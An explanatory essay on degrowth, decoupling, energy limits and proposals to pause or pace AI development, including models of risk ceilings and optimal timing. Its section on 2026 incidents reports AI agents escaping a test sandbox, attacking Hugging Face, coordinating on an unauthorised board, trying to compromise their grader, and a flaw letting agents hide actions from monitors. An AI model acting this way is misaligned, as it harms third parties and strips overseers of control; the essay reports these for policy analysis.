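The economist Herman Daly built his steady-state economics around throughput, the flow of materials and energy that an economy takes from nature and returns as waste. He wanted people to use renewable resources no faster than they regenerate, use up non-renewable ones no faster than substitutes become available, and release waste no faster than nature can absorb it. An economy that kept to these rules could still improve its medicine, music and machines. Daly called such improvement "development" to distinguish it from growth. He thought growth became "uneconomic" once it did more harm than good.

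Giorgos Kallis and Jason Hickel go further, because they think that rich countries have already passed the level at which they could stop. Their case has four premises:

1. Rich countries use more energy and materials than the planet can sustain.
2. While their output grows, better technology cannot reduce this use fast enough.
3. People in rich countries can live well on less if governments share income and provide good public services.
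4. Governments can shrink output on purpose without causing the unemployment and debt crises of a recession.

There is strong evidence that rich countries emit too much carbon, but the evidence that they use too many materials is less clear. Naudé cites an estimate that the world should cut its use of materials from over 90 billion tonnes a year to 50 billion. But a tonne of sand does much less damage than a tonne of mercury, so total weight is a crude measure of damage. Degrowth supporters answer that mining, clearing land and processing materials do harm whatever the material.

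Richer people report being more satisfied with their lives in surveys, with no obvious ceiling, and critics cite this against the claim that people can live well on less. But each doubling of income adds about the same amount of satisfaction, so a thousand dollars adds far less to a rich person's satisfaction than to a poor person's. Spaniards live several years longer than Americans on less than two-thirds of the income, which suggests that good health does not require American levels of output.

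The least tested part of the case for degrowth is the claim that governments can shrink an economy without a crisis. Hickel proposes shorter working hours and guaranteed public jobs to share the remaining work, but no country has tried this on a national scale. Ivan Savin and Jeroen van den Bergh reviewed 561 studies of degrowth in 2024 and judged that almost 90% offered opinions rather than analysis.

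World poverty makes it harder to stop growth. In 2016, output per person in Western Europe was about 2.6 times the world average. If world output stopped growing and were shared equally, the average West European's share would fall by over 60%. Hickel and Kallis avoid part of this problem by letting poor countries grow, but then world output would probably keep rising even if rich countries' output shrank.

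### Whether growth can be green

Supporters of green growth, for their part, assume that technology can reduce the damage per unit of output faster than output rises, and that governments will tax or restrict pollution enough to make this happen in time. They add that richer countries find it easier to pay for the change.

People can also spend the gains from growth on things that pollute. A driver who buys a more efficient car may spend the fuel savings on a flight, which economists call a rebound effect. The usual answer is to cap or tax emissions directly, so that people cannot cancel out the gain. This again requires governments to act, which they have often failed to do.

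Whether output can grow while damage falls is partly settled. Economists call it relative decoupling when damage grows more slowly than output, and absolute decoupling when damage falls while output grows. Jefim Vogel and Hickel looked for absolute decoupling of carbon dioxide emissions in 36 high-income countries between 2013 and 2019, counting the emissions from making imported goods. They found it in 11: Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, France, Germany, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom. This shows that emissions can fall while an economy grows, and that rich countries can achieve this without just moving their factories abroad.

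Vogel and Hickel calculated that, at the rates these 11 countries achieved, they would take more than 220 years on average to cut their emissions by 95%. To stay within their share of the carbon that the world can still emit while limiting warming to 1.5°C, they would have had to decouple about ten times faster by 2025. This calculation assumes an equal share for every person in the world, which rich countries have never accepted. A less strict temperature target would lower the required rate.

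Britain is one of the best cases over a longer period. Its government reported that emissions within the country halved between 1990 and 2022 while the economy grew by 79%. That is a fall of about 2.1% a year. The UN Environment Programme calculated in 2024 that world emissions would have to fall by 4% a year until 2035 to keep warming below 2°C, and by 7.5% a year for 1.5°C. The table shows how fast emissions per unit of output must fall to reach those rates, with and without growth.

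| Case | Yearly fall in emissions | Yearly fall in emissions per unit of output |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1990–2022 | 2.1% | 3.9% |
| 2°C target with no growth | 4% | 4% |
| 2°C target with 2% growth | 4% | 5.9% |
| 1.5°C target with no growth | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| 1.5°C target with 2% growth | 7.5% | 9.3% |

If Britain had cut emissions per unit of output as fast as it did but with no economic growth, its total emissions would have fallen at nearly the pace needed to limit warming to 2°C, but only about half the pace needed for 1.5°C. Ending growth would help, but most of the cuts would still have to come from replacing coal, oil and gas. It might also slow that replacement, since people build fewer power stations and buy fewer new cars when the economy is stagnant. Britain's progress also came partly from switching electricity generation from coal to gas and wind, and it cannot repeat the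 switch from coal now that its last coal plant has closed.

Global carbon emissions have grown more slowly than economic output but were still rising in 2025. The record on materials is worse, as the UN's *Global Resources Outlook 2024* found that extraction had tripled in 50 years. Hickel and Kallis are right that green growth has not yet happened on the scale its supporters promise. Their prediction that it cannot happen is less certain, because solar panels and batteries became cheap only recently.

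### The electricity that AI uses

AI could affect this race in both directions. In *Energy and AI* (April 2025), the International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5% of the world total. It expected their use to grow by about 15% a year, mainly because of AI, and reach about 945 terawatt-hours by 2030, just under 3% of the world total. The burden is heavier in places where many data centres share one grid.

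The IEA also estimated that existing AI applications could cut emissions from energy by about 5% by 2035 if companies used them widely, for example to run power grids and factories more efficiently. This cut would be several times the emissions from data centres. But the savings are much less certain than the electricity demand, and the IEA warned that nothing yet guaranteed such wide use. Companies can also use AI to find and extract more oil. AI's effect on the climate will depend mostly on whether clean power stations supply the data centres and whether governments limit fossil fuels.

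### Growth and waste heat

Energy use can't grow forever, even if the energy is clean, because nearly all of it ends up as heat. Naudé, who expects growth to end within 400 years, takes his calculation from the physicist Tom Murphy. The world uses about 18 terawatts of power, and the Earth absorbs about 121,500 terawatts of sunlight. If energy use grows by 2.3% a year, it rises almost tenfold every century, since 1.023¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.7.

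A warmer body gives off more heat, in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature measured from absolute zero. The Earth's new temperature is therefore

T(new) = T(now) × [(sunlight + waste heat)/sunlight]^(1/4)

With a starting temperature of 15°C, or 288 degrees above absolute zero, this gives the following results.

| Years from now | Energy use (terawatts) | Warming from waste heat alone |
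|---|---|---|
| 100 | 175 | 0.1°C |
| 200 | 1,700 | 1°C |
| 300 | 16,500 | 9°C |
| 400 | 160,500 | 68°C |

The oceans would reach boiling point after about 414 years. Solar panels would add less heat, because the Earth would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway. But they could never supply more energy than the sunlight that reaches them. With slower growth of 1% a year, the oceans would take about 950 years to boil.

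Naudé uses the same method to get a figure of 26 years for a world with superintelligence, but he makes a slip. He assumes that the economy grows by 35% a year and that energy use grows 0.9 times as fast, which is 31.5%, but then divides by 35%. The correct answer is about 30 years.

Economists can accept this physics and still reject the premise that energy use must grow with output. Output measures the value of what people buy, and value can rise without more energy. A phone that replaces a camera, a map and a shelf of records may use less energy than they did and be worth more to its owner. Murphy replies that if output grew for ever on a fixed energy supply, energy would become a vanishingly small part of the economy and one person could eventually afford to buy all of it, which would be absurd for something everyone needs.

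But if energy were scarce, its price would rise, so its share of spending need not vanish. To keep output growing, people would have to keep finding more valuable uses for the same supply, and nobody knows whether they could do so for centuries. Energy use on Earth must eventually stop growing, but output might not. Since this limit is centuries away, it is a poor reason to stop growth now, when carbon dioxide is a much nearer problem.

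### MacAskill on the danger of standing still

The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that stopping would itself be dangerous. He compares humanity to a climber on a cliff without a rope, who will eventually tire and fall if she stays where she is and is safe only at the top. Had technology stopped in the 1920s, people would have gone on burning fossil fuels with no affordable solar or nuclear power to replace them. MacAskill's argument applies the same reasoning to the present:

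1. Today's technology includes lasting dangers, such as nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and dependence on fossil fuels.
2. If development stopped, these dangers would remain, while the means of escaping them would no longer improve.
3. The longer the stop lasted, the more likely a catastrophe would become.

The survival formula implies that permanently stopping growth would eventually end in catastrophe if any constant hazard remained, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner show. MacAskill thinks stagnation could happen without anyone choosing it, because discoveries are getting harder and falling birth rates will eventually leave fewer people to make them.

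A critic could argue that people can escape the danger without new inventions. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and has about 12,000 now, mainly because governments agreed to dismantle them. Solar panels, wind turbines and nuclear reactors already exist, so stopping today would be less dangerous than stopping in the 1920s. But nobody can erase the knowledge of how to make a bomb or a virus. And in 2023 the International Energy Agency found that about 35% of the emission cuts on its path to net zero in 2050 depended on technologies that were not yet on the market.

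Degrowth supporters instead answer that MacAskill's argument is about halting technology, which they do not propose. Hickel wants less production of things such as fast fashion, private jets and advertising, and more public spending on renewable energy and medicine. The world spends about 2% of its output on research and development. If output fell by 30%, that share would have to rise to only 2.9% to fund the same amount of research.

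This reply works well for a few decades but less well for a permanent steady state. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020) found that the productivity of American research halves about every 13 years, so research effort has to double in that time to sustain the same rate of progress. If output stayed constant and research started at 2% of it, research would absorb the whole economy within about 75 years. Progress would have to slow long before that, unless machines took over much of the research. Smaller markets would also reduce the learning from mass production that made solar panels cheap.

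Useful invention can continue with lower throughput, but a permanently constant economy would probably slow it. This slowdown would matter more if humanity still needs many difficult inventions to become safe than if it already has the tools and lacks only the will to use them.

### Starting again without easy coal

Industrialising might be harder the second time. Early miners dug coal close to the surface with hand tools, but much of what remains is so deep that people need pumps, drills and electricity to reach it. Meadows and colleagues feared that the survivors of a collapse would have very little left to build a new society with. If they could never rebuild, the collapse would count as an existential catastrophe even if most people survived it.

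Wood could not have fully replaced coal in the first Industrial Revolution. The historian E. A. Wrigley estimated that by 1850 England and Wales would have needed woodland covering one and a half times their area to match the energy they got from coal. A country that relied on its forests could have had some ironworks and steam engines, but not industry on the Victorian scale.

Survivors would have advantages the Victorians lacked. They could reuse steel, copper and aluminium from abandoned cities, which would take far less energy than smelting ore. If some books and skills survived, they would also know that germs cause disease and how a generator works. The scientist Lewis Dartnell has suggested that they could combine charcoal, wood gas and water power. Brazil still makes some of its iron with charcoal, and nearly a million vehicles ran on wood gas during the Second World War. Some coal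 also remains in open-pit mines, where people could dig it without going underground.

*Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026) describes scenarios in which a civilisation repeatedly collapses and recovers, but the recovery depends on the assumption that the planet's resources partly replenish between collapses. Coal, unlike forests, cannot do so within a few generations.

Lack of coal would therefore probably make a second industrialisation slower and smaller, and might delay it by centuries. It is weaker evidence that recovery would be impossible, since people would have a very long time to try. MacAskill still sees this as a reason to leave easily reached coal in the ground, which would limit climate change now and keep a reserve for survivors of a later collapse.

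## Slowing AI development

Slowing AI development need not end economic growth. *AI 2040: Plan A*, published by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, proposes that the United States and China pause work on the most advanced AI for a couple of years. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, says in Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* that he and his colleagues are "not exactly de-growthers". The Semafor columnist thinks existing models could support years of growth during the pause.

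Proposals to slow AI differ in what they would restrict and for how long. A permanent ban would prevent anyone from building AI beyond some level of capability. A conditional pause would stop development until a stated condition holds, such as agreement among scientists that the next step is safe. Pacing would let development continue but limit its speed. Differential technological development would change the order of inventions.

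### Bans and pauses

In an open letter in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. They wanted laboratories to spend the time agreeing on safety rules, and governments to impose a moratorium if they refused. No major laboratory paused, and Musk announced his own AI company in July.

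In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. That year's models could hardly act as agents or deceive anyone, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a fair point about laboratory research, but governments could have used the time to write laws and train inspectors, which takes years whatever the models can do.

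The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025 had no time limit. Its signatories, who included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, wanted to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it, which makes the prohibition a conditional pause. Häggström would similarly require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He concedes that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a total ban. Opponents can object that scientists may never agree, which would make the pause permanent in practice. Supporters can answer that nobody should build a machine while experts still disagree about whether it would kill everyone.

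Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the case for the strictest halt in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their argument has four premises:

1. Developers train AI systems without being able to choose their goals directly.
2. A superintelligence trained in this way would probably end up with goals its developers did not intend.
3. Pursuing almost any such goals would lead it to take the resources that humans need to live.
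4. Humanity would not get a second attempt.

Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty under which an international body would monitor anyone who owns more than about eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024, and states would be ready to destroy data centres that broke the rules. Critics mostly attack the second and third premises of their argument. If Amodei is right that models pick up humanlike characters from their training text, any unintended goals they develop might be less extreme. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that the behaviour of today's models is poor evidence about systems far more capable than people.

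Even they do not insist on a permanent halt, since they hope that people with enhanced intelligence might solve the problem. A permanent ban would give up whatever help advanced AI could provide against nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens. That loss matters much more to someone who puts the risk of superintelligence killing everyone at 10% than to someone who thinks it almost certain.

### The incidents and pauses of 2026

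In July 2026 OpenAI was testing about 1,200 AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, on cybersecurity problems. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, reports that the agents escaped their isolated test environment and hundreds attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board and tried to compromise the system that was grading them. Amodei accepts that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. He adds that other companies, including Anthropic, have had similar but less severe incidents.

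OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported in August. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September. OpenAI gave two reasons: the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its own safety rules. It also expanded its monitoring, which adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. Anthropic announced on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

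OpenAI paused again in September after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI set teams of agents to break out of its restricted environments, and some reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI repaired the flaws and resumed training on 1 October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, had reported in late September that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

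These pauses were small, and the company set the conditions for ending them and decided when it had met them. Outside reviewers from METR and Redwood Research found further weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this when The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported it on 23 October. Eleven days can be enough to repair security faults, but finding out why agents attack systems that nobody asked them to attack is likely to take much longer.

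### Proposals to pace AI

Employees of AI companies asked governments to slow the most advanced AI in an open letter of July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*. Amodei backed the idea in September. He gave two reasons, that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and that the Hugging Face attack could have been catastrophic with more capable agents. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over computers across the whole internet. His plan has three steps:

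1. Each leading AI company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government help.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

Amodei thinks one or two extra years of alignment research could greatly reduce the danger, because researchers can learn much more from today's models about what can go wrong. Sam Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Musk endorsed the call to slow down too, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Holding back releases would do little to prevent accidents during testing. About 95% of the agents in the July incident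 ran an internal research model.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed legislation that would include a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development. He called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are large, and he believes people can build it safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the first reason no longer applies if every country joins the pause. He wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause in that case. He also says Amodei does not explain why he believes safe development is possible, or how Anthropic would notice if it were not.

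In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan summarises four more detailed options that the AI Futures Project has published for a leading AI company.

| Option | The project's example |
|---|---|
| Temporary pause | All computing power goes to serving customers |
| Compute floors | At least 70% of computing for customers and 25% for published safety research |
| Older research tools | Companies use only models at least nine months old to do AI research |
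| Risk ceiling | Each company may run a 1% existential risk a month, as judged by outside assessors |

The compute floors would leave at most 5% of compute for making models more capable. The risk ceiling is less strict than it looks, because three companies each running a 1% risk every month would together have about a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe within a year.

Governments have mostly resisted limits on the speed of AI development. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". China's state-run *Global Times* described Amodei's plan as an attempt to keep American control of the technology. The two governments did agree to a hotline for AI incidents. In late September, the White House and six technology companies also signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside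 auditors.

A binding American law would probably need enough support to override a veto. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Rob Wiblin calculates that an override takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House of Representatives. Democrats won 56 Senate seats and at least 250 House seats in the November elections, so many Republicans would have to join them. Wiblin reports that four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, want to keep AI safety rules even if the rules slow development. He expects narrower measures, such as whistleblower protections and mandatory incident reporting, to pass more easily.

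### Changing what comes first

Bostrom proposed differential technological development in 2002, reasoning that even if people cannot prevent a technology for ever, they can influence the order in which technologies arrive. Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues developed the idea in 2022 by distinguishing three kinds of protective technology: those that make a dangerous technology safer, as a containment system does for a reactor; those that defend against its misuse; and those that replace it. Buterin's d/acc also requires that defences not concentrate power.

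In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, apply similar reasoning to AI research. They would first define the level of automation at which AI research becomes dangerous. If companies passed that level, governments would encourage them to move resources from the riskiest work to making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. Fist and his colleagues are not certain that pacing the research would do more good than harm, so their 23 recommendations are meant to be worth adopting even if AI never automates its own development.

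It can be hard to tell in advance which research is protective. Reinforcement learning from human feedback began partly as a safety method for training systems on goals that people find hard to write down. It then helped make ChatGPT a commercial success, which intensified the race to develop AI. Air filters and disease monitoring are safer choices because they do not make AI more powerful, but they would not stop a hostile AI. Research on controlling AI is more relevant to the main danger, but it is also more likely to speed up AI development.

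### When delay buys safety

Delay reduces total risk only if people use the time to produce protection faster than danger builds up while they wait. Gan expresses this as a formula for the cumulative risk that one month's pause removes:

saving = *m* × *A* − *w*

Here *m* is roughly the share of all later hazard that a month of safety research removes, *A* is the cumulative risk still ahead, and *w* is the hazard from existing models during that month. If a full-speed programme has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, *A* is 1.386. With *m* at 0.086 and *w* at 0.002, a month's pause at the start removes about 0.117 from cumulative risk and lowers the chance of catastrophe to about 72%. If safety research achieves nothing, *m* is zero and the pause only adds risk.

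A month's pause reduces risk less the later it comes, because the models in use by then are more dangerous and there is less future risk for new knowledge to reduce. In Gan's 18-month scenario, a pause with the usual amount of safety research becomes harmful from about month 16.

Waiting for better models before pausing can still help if they make safety research more productive, as Amodei expects. Gan compares 12-month pauses that start at different times in an 18-month period, which begins once AI can fully automate software engineering. If safety research becomes three times as productive over that period, starting at once is still best. If half of the early knowledge also stops being useful as models change, the best time to start is just after month nine, but this lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 30% to 27%. Because the comparison covers only this period, it does not show whether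 a pause in 2023 would have been worthwhile.

### Gan's ceiling and deadline

Gan mainly asks whether a government can promise to limit both danger and delay. The government would cap the hazard each month. It would also promise that AI will reach each level of capability at most 12 months later than it would have at full speed, so that a rival cannot take the lead. The government has to choose its rules before it knows how productive safety research will be.

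In the model, a laboratory divides its computing power between customers, research that makes AI more capable, and safety research. Computing power doubles every six months. At full speed, AI takes 18 months to go from automating software engineering to outperforming the best human experts at almost all mental work. The hazard at any moment is

hazard = [*h* + *k* × speed] × exp(−*S*)

where *h* is the state risk from existing models, *k* × speed is the step risk from building stronger ones, and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. Both *h* and *k* rise as AI becomes more capable. Adding 0.69 to *S* halves the hazard.

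The ceiling in Gan's scenario is 0.049 a month, or about 1.6% for each of three companies. He works out whether the two promises are compatible as follows:

1. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state risk would be 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. Safety research must therefore halve it about 5.8 times.
2. If the laboratory used all its computing for safety, each halving would take 2.9 months at Gan's central value for productivity. The whole task would take at least 17.2 months.
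3. The laboratory has 30 months, the 18 it would take at full speed plus the 12 of permitted delay.
4. Productivity must therefore be at least 17.2/30, or 57%, of the central value. Below that, no policy can keep both promises.

This is a minimum, because the laboratory must also use some of its computing to develop AI. In Gan's most cautious plan, the laboratory uses all its computing for safety research in the first year. Computing power quadruples in that time, so the laboratory can then repeat its original programme with 12.5% of its computing instead of 50%, and use the rest for safety. The table compares this plan with less cautious versions.

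| Plan | Lowest productivity that keeps both promises | Loss of services over five years | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | Breaks the ceiling at the central value | None | 75% |
| A year of safety work, then all spare computing on safety | 69% of the central value | 13% | 8% at 69% productivity, 2% at the central value |
| A year of safety work, then 5% of computing on safety | 108% | 4.7% | 9% at the central value |
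| 7.5 months of safety work, then 40% of computing on safety | 100% | 4.1% | 8% at the central value |

If anything, the comparison between 8% and 75% understates the danger of full speed, because the 8% assumes less productive safety research, and full speed would be even more dangerous under that assumption. But the 13% loss doesn't reflect how hard the plan would be to carry out. Customers would get nothing for the first 30 months, and a company without customers would struggle to pay for computing power that doubles every six months. The model assumes that this growth continues anyway.

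All these figures rest on the AI Futures Project's judgments. The project supplied the 75% risk, the 18 months and the one year that a rival would need to catch up. It also judged that strict safety rules could cut the risk to 40%. Gan assumes that a 12-month pause would achieve the same reduction, and from this he derives his central value, that a month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3% of later hazard. Nobody has measured this effect. He also cites surveys of AI researchers that give median risks of only 5 to 10%. If the full-speed risk were 10% and everything else, including the ceiling, stayed the same, the final model would need about two halvings instead of nearly six.

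A monthly ceiling is also a weak guarantee by itself. A laboratory that stayed at Gan's ceiling for 30 months would have a 77% chance of causing a catastrophe. The low figures in the table come from keeping the hazard far below the ceiling for most of that time. A limit on cumulative risk would be a better guarantee, but it would depend just as much on how productive safety research is.

If the productivity of safety research is zero, some forms of pacing raise the chance of catastrophe. Limiting capability research to 7.7% of the laboratory's computing would raise it by 5.4 percentage points, because dangerous models would be in use for longer. Making researchers use models 21 months old would raise it by 16.8 points, because most of the resulting delay would come near the end, when the models are most dangerous. Advocates of pacing therefore need evidence that safety research works, as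 well as evidence that AI is dangerous.

### Whether rivals would catch up

Trump's objection assumes that if American companies slowed down, Chinese ones would keep their speed. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* disputes this. It estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow American companies. They learn from the outputs of American models and use methods that others have already shown to work. If American companies held each new model back for six months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of material to learn from. Limits on American computing would shrink the American lead, but probably not eliminate it.

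This reply fails if Chinese developers can get the models anyway. Wiblin thinks the Chinese government may already be able to steal model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei would combine pacing with better protection against theft and tighter controls on exports of advanced chips. Chip controls could preserve the lead, but they also make it easier for the Chinese government to see pacing as a plan to hold China back, which could hinder the global agreement Amodei wants.

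In Gan's model, if the United States' lead allowed a delay of only six months, safety research would have to reach at least 72% of the central productivity instead of 57%. A smaller lead therefore strengthens the case for an international agreement, because a country acting alone might not have enough time to make its AI safe.

Companies in the same country are rivals too. A company that slows down alone may lose customers and researchers to the others. An agreement to slow down together may break American competition law, because a court could treat it as a conspiracy to restrict output. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that existing exemptions for joint research give only partial protection. Governments would probably have to approve such agreements or impose the limits themselves.

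### What happens during and after a pause

A pause on training leaves existing models in use, so their state risk continues. This is a minor problem if the pause comes early. In Gan's scenario, the first model adds only about 0.02 to cumulative risk during a one-year pause. A later pause would also need to restrict dangerous uses of existing models. OpenAI partly did this in September, when it stopped training its most advanced models and using them internally.

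Companies might also keep buying chips during a pause and then race ahead when it ended. Gan finds that after a 12-month pause at the start, a laboratory that went back to its usual share of research would finish only about five months late. Catching up could even reduce state risk, because the laboratory would spend less time with each dangerous model, but this benefit could disappear if step risk rises more than proportionally with speed. A cap on research computing that outlasted the pause would prevent the rush and free the extra chips for safety work.

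### Checking that companies comply

Large data centres are hard to hide, and inspectors may be able to tell whether chips are training a model or serving customers. It is much harder to tell safety research from research that makes AI more capable. A company that had to use 25% of its computing for safety research could relabel some of its ordinary work as safety research. Requiring it to publish that research would help, but might also give useful methods to rivals.

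A risk ceiling is even harder to enforce, because it depends on the kind of probability estimate that Narayanan and Kapoor reject. Limits on computing power don't require such an estimate, because inspectors can count chips, but they control only the pace of development. The remaining risk then depends on how well the safety research works.

Evaluators inside companies could check more than chips if they had enough access. Mowshowitz reports that companies have not let them see everything employees can, partly to protect trade secrets. Even with limited access, METR and Redwood found a way for agents to evade OpenAI's monitors. Agreements between hostile governments would need stronger proof of compliance, and Fist and colleagues want more research on technology that could verify it without revealing secrets. Without such technology, each government might suspect the other of cheating and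 start cheating too.

### Powers that outlast the emergency

Governments would need new powers to inspect data centres and stop training. In *Locked Down*, Leicht sees American officials already moving towards restricting open models and giving intelligence agencies more influence over AI policy. He thinks governments often roll back part of such measures but usually keep some of them. He expects more state control because the security risks are real, and he worries that it will put the most advanced AI in the hands of spies or unpredictable political appointees.

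The usual safeguard is an expiry date, but legislators can extend it. The US Congress set several surveillance powers in the 2001 Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005, but later made most of them permanent and kept renewing others until 2020. Fist and colleagues would avoid creating agencies that officials could easily misuse, and would limit only AI work that could cause serious and irreversible harm. This makes abuse less likely, though officials would still decide what counts as dangerous. A stronger safeguard would end the powers automatically unless a large majority of legislators voted to keep them. That rule could also end a pause before researchers had made the next models safe.

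## Weighing people alive now against the long-run future

How long a pause should last depends partly on whose interests count. Suppose launching superintelligence today would carry a 20% chance of killing everyone, and 20 more years of safety research would halve that chance. The wait would greatly improve the prospects of everyone who might live over the next billion years, but more than a billion people alive today would die before superintelligence could bring them any medical benefits. Waiting is clearly worthwhile on the impersonal view, which counts everyone who may ever exist, but it may be a mistake on the person-affecting view, which counts only people who already exist. Nick Bostrom has argued from both views, in works published more than twenty years apart.

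### The price of delay and the value of safety

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom starts with an apparent argument for settling space quickly. Our galaxy belongs to the Virgo Supercluster, which has about ten trillion stars. If each star could support ten billion people, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people at a time. If each person lived for a century, every second of delay in settling it would prevent tens of trillions of possible lives.

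He nevertheless concludes that utilitarians, who want the greatest total well-being, should put safety far ahead of speed, because a delay loses only a small part of the future and extinction loses all of it. If each year of the future is equally valuable, cutting existential risk by one percentage point offsets a delay of 1% of the future's length. For a future of a billion years, that is ten million years.

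The ten million years is a measure of value rather than a practical proposal, because state risks would almost certainly destroy a civilisation that waited that long. But if the state hazard is 0.1% a year, a 20-year wait would raise humanity's overall chance of survival from the 80% of an immediate launch to about 88%, with about a 98% chance of surviving the wait and a 90% chance of surviving the launch.

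Bostrom added in 2003 that someone with a person-affecting view should accept only a modified version of this conclusion. People alive now can enjoy a new technology only if it arrives before they die, so speed matters more to them.

### Counting only people who already exist

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) works out what this view implies for AI. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who may die in surgery but will certainly die without it. He rejects the comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette, because a person who declines to play is safe. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. A year's delay that lowered the risk of universal death by 0.75 percentage points would save about as many lives, on average, as were lost by waiting.

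The simplest version of his argument compares an immediate launch with never launching at all:

1. Without superintelligence, the average person alive today has about 40 years left. World life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is just over 30.
2. With it, medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, whose chance of dying is about 0.07% a year. At that rate, people would live for another 1/0.0007 years on average, or about 1,400.
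3. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, the expected remaining lifespan is (1 − x) × 1,400 years.

The launch raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence gave people only 20 extra years, for a total of 60, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good as ordinary ones, the limit would rise to 67%.

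The calculation also treats 1,400 years as 35 times as valuable as 40. Few people would flip a coin to double their remaining life or die at once, which suggests that they value extra years less as their lives get longer. Bostrom's central estimate, taken from health economics, is that the value of a life is proportional to its length raised to the power 0.74. Applied directly to these two lifespans, this makes the longer one about 14 times as valuable and lowers the highest acceptable risk of death to 93%. Someone who thought 1,400 years only twice as good as 40 would accept a risk of at most 50%.

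### How long to wait

A 97% limit does not mean that people should launch at 96%, because they could wait for the risk to fall. In Bostrom's timing model, the risk starts at p₀ and safety research reduces it to p₀ × exp(−rt) after t years. If the risk falls by 10% a year, r is about 0.105. People die at a rate m₀ of 1/40 a year before the launch and m₁ of 1/1,400 a year after a successful one. Waiting is worthwhile until the risk falls to

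p* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

Below this level, waiting longer loses people more years of life through deaths before the launch than it gains them through a safer launch. The best wait is therefore ln(p₀/p*)/r years, or zero if p₀ is below p*. The table applies this formula to a starting risk of 50%, and its last column assumes people also discount later years of life by 3% a year.

| Yearly fall in risk | Best wait | Risk at launch | Best wait with discounting |
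|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% | 29 years |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% | 15 years |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% | 11 years |
| 20% | 7.3 years | 10% | 7.8 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% | 1.7 years |

Without discounting, both very fast and very slow safety progress favour an early launch, while rates in between favour the longest waits. If the risk falls by 90% a year, researchers soon make the system safe enough. If it falls by 1% a year, a year's work lowers a 50% risk by only half a percentage point, while 2.5% of people die that year.

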